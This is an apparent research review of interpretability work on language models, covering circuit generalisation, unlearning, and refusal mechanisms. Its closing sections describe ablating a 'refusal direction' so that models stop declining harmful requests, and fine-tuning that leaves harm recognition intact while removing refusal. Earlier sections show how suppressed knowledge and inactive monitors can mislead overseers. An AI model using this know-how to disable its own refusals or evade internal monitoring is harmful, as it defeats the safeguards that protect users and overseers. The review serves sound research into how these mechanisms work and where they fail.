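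The account is incomplete, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option didn't consistently fix the answers, as it should have if that detection alone caused the problem. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. They suspect that harm detection is spread over many layers, and some of the relevant activity also falls outside the features they could extract. They also don't know how the mechanism arose. The base model, before Anthropic's later training, answered every question correctly.

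Steering worked far better here than in the triage study, and two differences probably matter. Goel and colleagues knew the model could answer every question because it did so without the harmful statement, whereas Basu and colleagues had no such behavioural proof for the hazards that Qwen missed. Goel and colleagues also traced the interference to particular heads before intervening, while Basu and colleagues derived their steering directions from average differences between cases.

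The researchers looked for an override because they already had a set of prompts on which accuracy collapsed. If they had studied the answer-selection heads only on ordinary questions, they would have found a clean mechanism with 100% accuracy and no sign of the refusal feature's effect.

### Training that leaves the mechanism in place

In harm pressure, a sentence in the prompt switches the override on. Training can change a mechanism's effect more permanently while barely changing the mechanism itself.

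Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They used the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and each m is the activation of the corresponding neuron on the current input. When m is large, the block adds a lot of v to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of them promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these directions could affect the output.

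They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors and the rest of the weights had hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the same direction.

Small changes throughout the network shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. In the formula, the m's for the toxic vectors fell while the v's stayed the same. Lee and colleagues describe the toxic capability as bypassed rather than removed, and they could restore the toxic output by reactivating the vectors.

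A search of the weights for toxic vectors would therefore give much the same result before and after training, although the model's behaviour had changed a great deal. Monitoring the activations would reveal the change. This differs in practice from harm pressure, where the "correct answer" features were both present and active while the model gave wrong answers.

The lower activations alone don't show how much of the drop in toxicity came from these vectors, because training made small changes throughout the model and other neurons could also have contributed. To measure the vectors' share, a researcher would have to lower the same activations by the same amount in the original model and see how far its toxicity fell. The finding that the vectors survived training does not depend on the result.

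### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Whether training removes a capability or only suppresses it matters most in unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers usually judge unlearning by checking that the model stops giving the unwanted answers and can still do everything else. A model can pass this test equally well whether training has removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

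In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous material, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more specifically that existing methods suppress the output while the hidden representations keep the information.

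Such conclusions rely on tools for detecting hidden knowledge, and researchers had rarely checked these tools on models where they knew the right answer. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built some. He invented 156 people, assigned each a birth city from a list of 12, and taught most of these facts to two small language models. He then compared three kinds of model:

- models that had learned the facts and kept them;
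- models that had never seen the facts chosen for unlearning;
- models trained to stop giving those answers while their lower layers stayed frozen, so that the facts had to remain there.

Accuracy on the questions barely distinguished the hidden facts from absent ones, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no ability to distinguish them. Internal measures did better, at 0.65 to 1.00. They included probes, relearning speed, and a method that reads off the model's provisional answer at each layer. To measure relearning speed, Kaleem retrained a model on half of the forgotten facts and checked whether the other half came back faster than in a model that had never learned them.

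The validated measures disagreed when he applied them to standard unlearning methods. In the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, the facts were gone by the probe measure, since a probe could recover the birth cities barely more often than from a model that had never learned them. But the unlearned models relearned the facts faster than a never-taught model. The difference was modest for negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from its old answers, and much clearer for a method that pushes activations on the unwanted material towards a random direction.

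A probe can mislead in both directions. In the triage study it may have found information that the model didn't use, and here it missed whatever makes relearning fast. "Not decodable" means only that this kind of probe couldn't read the information where the researcher looked. Relearning speed isn't a pure measure of stored knowledge either, since one unlearned model scored higher on it than the original model, which had forgotten nothing.

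A model that was never trained on facts about a person should not give that person's true birth city an especially low probability. In GPT-2 small, the never-taught model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9, while two models unlearned with negative preference optimisation gave it −33 and −36. Some of this drop was general damage, because the probability also fell for people whom no model had learned about. But in every unlearned model, the drop was larger for the facts it had been trained to forget. Unlearning had trained the models to avoid the correct answer, which is different from removing the fact.

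The results also suggest that hidden representations can change along with the output. With negative preference optimisation, the correct answer became less likely in the middle layers as well as at the end. The models were tiny, and Kaleem had added the facts through brief fine-tuning, so knowledge that a large model learns from many sources may be harder still to remove.

Developers seem to be able to remove a capability if they plan for it before training. Anthropic trained a model that routed each of several sensitive subjects to its own module, then deleted modules. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, both in removing the capability and in making the knowledge hard to restore by retraining.

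## Does a circuit predict what the model does on new inputs?

Goel and colleagues found harm pressure only when they added a new kind of sentence to their prompts. Researchers have to change the prompts to find out whether a circuit works the same way on new inputs as on the prompts used to discover it.

Researchers can use a circuit to predict a model's output in two ways. They can run the circuit on a new prompt, with the rest of the model ablated, and take its output as the prediction, or they can reason from the algorithm the circuit seems to implement. The two predictions can disagree, and both can be wrong.

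### Repeating both names

The IOI circuit detects which name occurs twice and outputs the other one. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small should struggle if both names occurred twice, so they added a sentence to the prompts. In the new prompts, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to somebody. In the control prompts, John has the good day.

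| Prompts | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was correct, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone was not responsible. But the model was still right 76.6% of the time. Read literally, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the names when both are duplicates, so the model should have been right only about half the time.

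*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested prompt variants in which the indirect object occurs two or three times. The published algorithm should fail on these prompts, but both the circuit and the full model still did well.

The circuit's success is an artefact of ablation. The published circuit uses its duplicate-detecting heads only at the second "John", and the ablation replaces their outputs elsewhere with averages. The circuit therefore never detects the second "Mary" as a repeat, which makes its task easier than the full model's. The full model seems to reuse the circuit's heads with extra connections feeding into them. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

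Someone who ran the circuit would therefore have predicted that the model would answer correctly, which was mostly right but for the wrong reason. Reasoning from the algorithm would have led to the badly wrong prediction that the model would perform at chance. Wang and colleagues thought a person could have found their misleading prompts without the circuit.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

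Interpreting a model nearly always means replacing it with something simpler. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) tested whether the simpler version stays accurate when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers simplified this head in several ways, such as by keeping only a few dimensions of the keys and queries that determine where it attends.

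A simplified version of the model using four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the model.

Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model well on unfamiliar structures, but it did slightly better than the original on more deeply nested sequences, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The size and direction of the error depended on the simplification and on the kind of new input, so a close match on one unfamiliar test set did not guarantee a close match on another.

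Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head that behaves like an induction head, then tested the simplified model on repeated names that the original had predicted correctly. It matched 75% of these predictions in Java but as few as 61% in programming languages absent from training. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

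These experiments simplified single heads in small models. Friedman and colleagues point out that a circuit simplifies much more at once, so it could diverge further from the model. They also mention a parallel in neuroscience, where some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with plain bars and grids could not have revealed what those cells do.

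### One task, several circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whole circuits on different versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and scored it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

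Across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in the list scored 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

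Sequence completion is the same kind of copying that Makou and colleagues studied, and its circuits transferred every time. This fits their finding that different-looking copying circuits are mostly interchangeable. Circuits for the other tasks did not always transfer, and comparing their connections would have revealed only some of the failures. Pairs that transferred in neither direction had the lowest median overlap, at 0.45. But pairs that transferred in only one direction had a median of 0.55, about the same as the 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In Qwen2.5-7B's entity-binding circuits, overlap and transfer both weakened as the objects' positions in the list got further apart.

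A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism. Each circuit contained only the top 5% of connections, so the search may have dropped a few that matter more on the other variant. When one variant's circuit works on the other but not the reverse, its mechanism may include the other's. Whatever the explanation, a circuit that scored well on one variant of a task often didn't score well on another, which limits its use for prediction.

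A good faithfulness score may also not show whether a search has found one circuit or combined two. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, the result scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on binding, and the one found on binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search had combined two circuits, since 28% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the binding circuit.

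Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, first groups prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then finds a circuit for every group. It worked best on the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. There, all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, although the researchers had given the method the number of variants. On the other 129 pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which anyone using these circuits for prediction would have to do first.

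### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether examining a model's internals on familiar inputs can predict which rule it will follow on new ones, rather than whether a circuit can imitate the model.

They trained 270 small transformers to label sequences of brackets as True or False. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets in the first j symbols, c(j) for the number of closing brackets, and n for the length of the sequence. Two rules fit the training data:

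Counting: True if o(n) = c(n)

Nesting: True if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

Every training sequence satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a model could get a perfect score using either one. The 1,000 new sequences had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule. A model that counts brackets would label them all True, and one that checks nesting would label them all False.

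| Sequence | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Familiar | True | True | True |
| ((() | Familiar | False | False | True |
| ))() | Familiar | False | False | False |
|)( | New | True | False | True |
| )()( | New | True | False | False |

The 270 models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random seeds and weight decay. Weight decay steadily shrinks a model's weights during training, which tends to remove parts that no longer help. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences. On the new ones, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the others fell in between, but one group behaved in a way the researchers had not planned for.

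### The leftover first-symbol circuit

Eighteen models labelled new sequences True if they began with an opening bracket and False if they began with a closing one. On familiar data, this rule would get all of the True sequences and half of the False ones right, for an accuracy of 75%. The models scored at least 99% on that data, so they must have used more than this rule there.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain a "vestigial" circuit that helped early in training, before the models had learned to count, and that training never removed. The 18 models that ended up with the first-symbol rule were all among the 30 with one layer and no weight decay. None of the 60 one-layer models with weight decay ended up with the rule. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting also seemed to go through a first-symbol phase. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the researchers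 inferred the circuit from behaviour and didn't locate its parts.

A circuit can have no effect on familiar data and still decide every answer on new data. Suppose a model answers True only if the counts match and the first symbol is an opening bracket. Any familiar sequence with matching counts is properly nested, so it starts with an opening bracket. All other familiar sequences fail the count check. The first-symbol check therefore never changes an answer on familiar data. On the new sequences, the counts always match, so the answer depends only on the first symbol.

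A model could also combine the two checks in other ways. Li and colleagues think the models learned to suppress the heuristic on familiar data. Either way, ablating the leftover circuit would not change accuracy on familiar sequences, so the circuit would appear to do nothing. The leftover circuit resembles the second route in the toy refusal model, except that it could be active on every familiar input and still go unnoticed.

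### Attention patterns that forecast the rule

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its attention on familiar sequences. They marked every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, since a single such violation means the brackets are not properly nested. They then looked for "hierarchical" heads, defined as those whose attention at the end of a sequence separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar sequences that contain both.

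The prediction was that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting rule's answer on more than half of the new sequences. Of the models that did so, 68% had such a head. The 96% is high partly because nesting was common, as only 2% of the two-layer models tended towards counting.

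A stricter test used models held out from the fitting. The researchers compared the head test with a classifier trained on general attention statistics, and with one that knew only the number of layers and heads and the weight decay. These are the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models, settings already seen | Held-out models, new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
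| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings gave the best forecast if similar models had already been tested, so there was no need to look inside the model. But they were almost useless when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, and looking inside then became worthwhile.

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question begins with "does", from the main clause, but a model that moves the first auxiliary to the front would begin with "doesn't". Having an attention head that attends to the main clause's verb on familiar sentences predicted the correct behaviour with an AUROC of 0.76.

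### Forecasts without causes

A head's presence can predict that a model will follow the nesting rule even when the head works against that rule. Li and colleagues tested what such heads do by making every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models with "violation-detecting" heads, which always attend to the violations, this made behaviour on new sequences less consistent with nesting. But in models with "sign-matching" heads, which attend to the violations only when the sequence ends in one, it made behaviour more consistent with nesting, so those heads had been suppressing the rule.

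This result holds for heads that the researchers classified by their attention on the new sequences. But when they classified heads by their attention on familiar sequences, as the forecast does, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar sequences also changed behaviour and consistently attended to violations on new ones.

In the question-forming models, the predictive heads seemed to have no causal role. Ablating them changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already used the bracket task to argue that causal intervention isn't the only basis for explaining behaviour.

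Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair predicts how a person responds to painkillers. Dyeing the hair would not change the response, but hair color is still a useful predictor. This kind of prediction only works if somebody has already established the correlation. Li and colleagues could do so because they had hundreds of similar models and knew how each one behaved on the new inputs, but nobody has hundreds of copies of a frontier model trained with different seeds.

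The ablation results also cast doubt on the usual circuit tests. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on new ones. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. An ablation on discovery prompts can therefore make a component look unimportant when the model depends on it for other inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on new data.

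### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that a model's internal causal mechanisms can predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a particular prompt correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as different wording or added typos.

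Their best method tests whether the model has computed the right intermediate value. In IOI, that value is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers take the activations that encode it on the new prompt and patch them into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the value is right, the model should switch to whichever name is in that position. The more often it does, the more likely the original answer is to be correct, according to the method.

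When the researchers changed the language of the names, Llama's IOI accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. It did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

The method depended on researchers knowing the mechanism and the task well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they know little about the mechanism beyond the part that chooses an option. The method scored 0.785 on familiar MMLU prompts, slightly worse than the 0.810 obtained by using confidence. In a task about price ranges with an unfamiliar currency format, it scored 0.856 when the researchers specified how to read the answer, but only 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

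Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers have strong causal effects but predict errors poorly. The model probably computes these values correctly even when its final answer is wrong. In the bracket models, conversely, predictive value did not guarantee a supporting causal role.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues predict the general rule a model will follow on new inputs without running the model on them. Huang and colleagues judge one answer at a time, using the model's activations on the new prompt. Their method could flag a doubtful answer while the model is in use, but it couldn't identify beforehand which prompts will produce errors. It also predicts only whether an answer is wrong, whereas error agreement requires a circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model.

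### A visual illusion for a language model

Reasoning from a mechanism can give a warning in advance. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, so its input doesn't directly include the length of a line. It counts the characters since the last line break, compares this count with the width of earlier lines, and computes whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one.

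The researchers then checked what these heads do in other kinds of text. In listings of code changes, the heads sometimes attended instead to the symbols "@@", which act as a separator there. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into a prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model got worse at predicting the line break. They call this a visual illusion, like the arrowheads that make one of two equal lines look longer.

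To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones that look like code, lowered it much more. The size of the drop correlated with how much each pair drew the counting heads' attention away, which makes the explanation much more convincing than the result for "@@" alone would. The comparison used a single prompt, although the illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

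*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later reported a line-breaking result similar to the weak correlation between ablation effects in the bracket models. Ablating the part of activation space that represents the character count had little effect at familiar line widths, but errors grew as the lines got wider.

### Too many tokens in an average

OpenAI researchers made a similar prediction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has few connections and circuits are much smaller. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

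An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.1. (These numbers are only an illustration.) A nested list with two open brackets then gives:

after 10 tokens: 2 / 10 = 0.2, so the model closes two brackets

after 40 tokens: 2 / 40 = 0.05, so the model closes only one

The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with all its other parts running. By the same reasoning, they expected unmatched brackets earlier in the text to mislead the model.

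Similarly capable models with ordinary, dense weights also failed on longer lists, even though the researchers had found the circuit in a different model. This doesn't show that the dense models also take an average, because many ways of tracking brackets could get worse with distance.

### Circuit stability

The predictions about line breaks and brackets each required a detailed study of one mechanism. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) proposes checking whether a model uses similar circuits for all parts of a task, which takes less work because it doesn't require working out what the circuits do. For each kind of problem, Sun measures how much ablating each connection changes the score. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between these measurements across kinds of problem.

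Sun compared Gemma 2 2B's circuits for adding numbers of one to eight digits. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that has learned it should treat a long number plus a short one much like a short number plus a long one. Gemma's circuits for the two orders fell into different groups, and its accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

A change of circuit isn't always a bad sign, so interpreting a stability score requires knowing which differences between inputs ought to matter. Adding brackets to an expression such as "not not True" cannot change its value, but Microsoft's phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without them, and its performance dropped by 40% when Sun added them. Brackets can change the value of expressions that combine "not" with "and", so different circuits are appropriate. The model's circuits differed there too, but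 its performance was steadier.

The evidence that stability predicts behaviour is weaker than the title suggests. Sun found circuits for the same kinds of problem used in the accuracy tests, so the study mainly shows that inconsistent circuits and inconsistent performance occur together. Sun did not predict performance on kinds of problem outside the circuit search. The grouping also depends on the chosen correlation cutoff. At 0.4, all 64 kinds of addition belong to one group, and most of the separate groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79.

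### What made prediction possible

The clearest successes came from narrow tasks where researchers understood the mechanism as an algorithm. They knew what quantity it computed, so they could work out what would make it fail. They would not have thought to try "@@" from a list of important heads, or to make the lists longer from a faithfulness score. Huang and colleagues relied on the same kind of knowledge, and their advantage disappeared on familiar MMLU prompts, where they had only a rough idea of the mechanism.

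These predictions could also have failed. If the extra sentence about John had caused as many errors as the one about Mary, or if random characters had disrupted line breaks as much as "@@" did, that would have been evidence against the proposed explanations.

However, the examples are probably a favourable sample. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, which are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This is sensible for research, but success on such tasks is weaker evidence about messier behaviour. Researchers are also less likely to publish failed attempts to fool a model than successful ones.

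Most of these predictions were about where a mechanism would break, which a researcher can confirm with a few well-chosen inputs. A prediction that the model will keep behaving as it should is correct only if, on every input the prediction covers, the mechanism works and nothing else in the model interferes.

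## What does locating refusal inside a model show?

Refusal is the strongest case so far of a safety mechanism located inside a model. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and refusals are easy to recognise and count. In 2024, researchers found that they could control refusal in many models through a single direction in activation space. A direction describes less of the mechanism than a circuit does, but the causal evidence for this one is unusually good.

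### Computing the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream just after the end of the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

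The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate direction. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

They then tested on new instructions whether the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction greatly reduced these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

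These results show that the direction affects refusal, but not what it represents. The two sets of instructions differ in harmfulness. They also differ in the model's response, because the models refuse almost everything in one set and almost nothing in the other. Suppose one number in the activations tracks harm and another tracks refusal:

harmful and refused = (1, 1)

harmless and accepted = (0, 0)

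The difference is (1, 1), which mixes harm and refusal. A harmful request that the model accepts, (1, 0), and a harmless one that it refuses, (0, 1), have the same projection onto this direction. Researchers need these mismatched cases to separate harm from refusal.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected these mismatched requests. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. At each position, they checked whether the activations for mismatched requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones.

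| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful | Accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless | Refused |

The activations group by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's decision at the second. The difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

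Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues told the two apart by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually leaves it at "No".

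The second half of that result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, and the refusal direction could be promoting the word without reflecting the model's judgement. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers acknowledged that the direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by eliciting refusal words. An example from Zhao and colleagues is more informative. When asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, the model says "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness should have pushed the model towards saying that the request was harmful.

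Models normally refuse requests they recognise as harmful, which is why adding the harmfulness direction can cause refusal. But Zhao and colleagues found that a model accepted some harmful requests even though its activations still represented them as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its representation of harm largely unchanged. As with harm pressure, anyone monitoring only this representation would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The representation can still be useful in a separate safeguard. On harmful requests that used persuasion, a detector built from Qwen2's harmfulness representation was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for the purpose.

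How strongly recognizing harmful or sensitive content leads to refusal varies between models and topics. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 and Mistral refused more than 93% of the time when researchers made them interpret inputs as harmful. But without the heads that carry out refusal, even a very large increase in harm recognition produced no refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar separation between recognition and response for political censorship in Chinese language models. Probes detected the sensitive subjects equally well, but the models' responses included factual answers, evasions and propaganda.

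*How Alignment Routes* (2026) comes closer to describing a circuit for this link. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, an attention head in the middle layers acts as a gate, and later heads amplify the signal towards refusal. The gate is easy to miss because in Qwen3-8B it accounts for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output. But disabling it suppressed most of the later-head contributions that the researchers tested. The paper describes the gate as a trigger rather than a self-contained refusal mechanism, because it depends on earlier components to detect the content.

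### Coupling the two signals

If refusals fail because recognition and refusal come apart, training might tie them together. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried this. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in the late layers. They then fine-tuned the model so that both signals would be strong on harmful prompts and neither would be active on harmless ones. For a harmful prompt, the penalty during training is

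max(0, m − harm) + max(0, m − refusal)

Here "harm" and "refusal" are the cosine similarities between the activations and each direction, and m is a target. If m is 0.5, for example, a prompt with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 has a penalty of 0 for harm and 0.4 for refusal, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues applied the same penalty while the model wrote its response, because models sometimes detected harmful content only as they produced it.

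The average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, without an increase in refusals of harmless requests. This suggests that the distinction between the signals is useful in practice. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because the training also taught the model to produce refusal text on harmful prompts. The directions shifted during training, so the researchers had to keep recomputing them. Anyone relying on a refusal direction would have to check it again after each update to the model.

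### What refusal responds to

A model represents much more about right and wrong than whether a request is harmful, and refusal might draw on all of it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether it does, mainly in OLMo-3 7B. The paper first identifies a moral subspace, a small set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text in three datasets of stories and everyday judgements.

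The causal test used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. One of the paper's illustrations pairs a request for help with embezzling an employer's funds with a request for help with managing them honestly. Copying activations from one request to the other changes two readings, one along the refusal direction and one along a direction for approving or disapproving moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay along the top k moral directions, and calculated

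R(k) = change from copying k moral directions / change from copying everything

| Moral directions copied | R for moral judgement | R for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the number of copied directions increased, moral judgement kept responding to more of the moral content, while refusal levelled off. Copying 16 directions reproduced only 24% of the effect on refusal, so about three-quarters of refusal's causal input lies outside the moral subspace. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33%, close to the plateau, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a narrow harm signal. The plateau is better evidence that the signal is narrow than that it represents harm, because the harm direction also leaves about two-thirds of the effect unexplained.

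Ablating the refusal direction reduced OLMo-3's refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, but its moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). So a model can stop refusing and still judge right and wrong about as well as before.

The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. The argument therefore depends more on the shape of the refusal curve, which recurred in a second batch of pairs. The outcomes in the table are also readings from inside the model, not the replies it gave. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests in a graded set, which left few refusals to measure.

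Llama 3.1 8B gave a different result. Copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive, and the evidence for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B is only correlational. Reblitz-Richardson treats the four-model comparison as a consistency check and only the OLMo-3 experiment as a full causal test. Even so, the Llama result is a good reason not to assume that refusal responds to the same information in every model that has a refusal direction.

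### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues selected one direction per model, which doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for any direction that does the same job: adding more of it makes refusal more likely, and ablating it stops refusals with little effect on harmless requests. They found whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all combinations

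a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

in which the b's are perpendicular directions and none of the a's is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although in the larger cones some of the directions worked much less well.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Removing one leaves the activations' component along the other unchanged at that layer, but that component can change in later layers, which compute nonlinear functions of what remains. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the component along the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this standard and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger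 effect.

This is consistent with the original experiment. If refusal needs several signals at once, removing any one of them can stop it, so a single direction can be necessary for refusal without being the whole mechanism.

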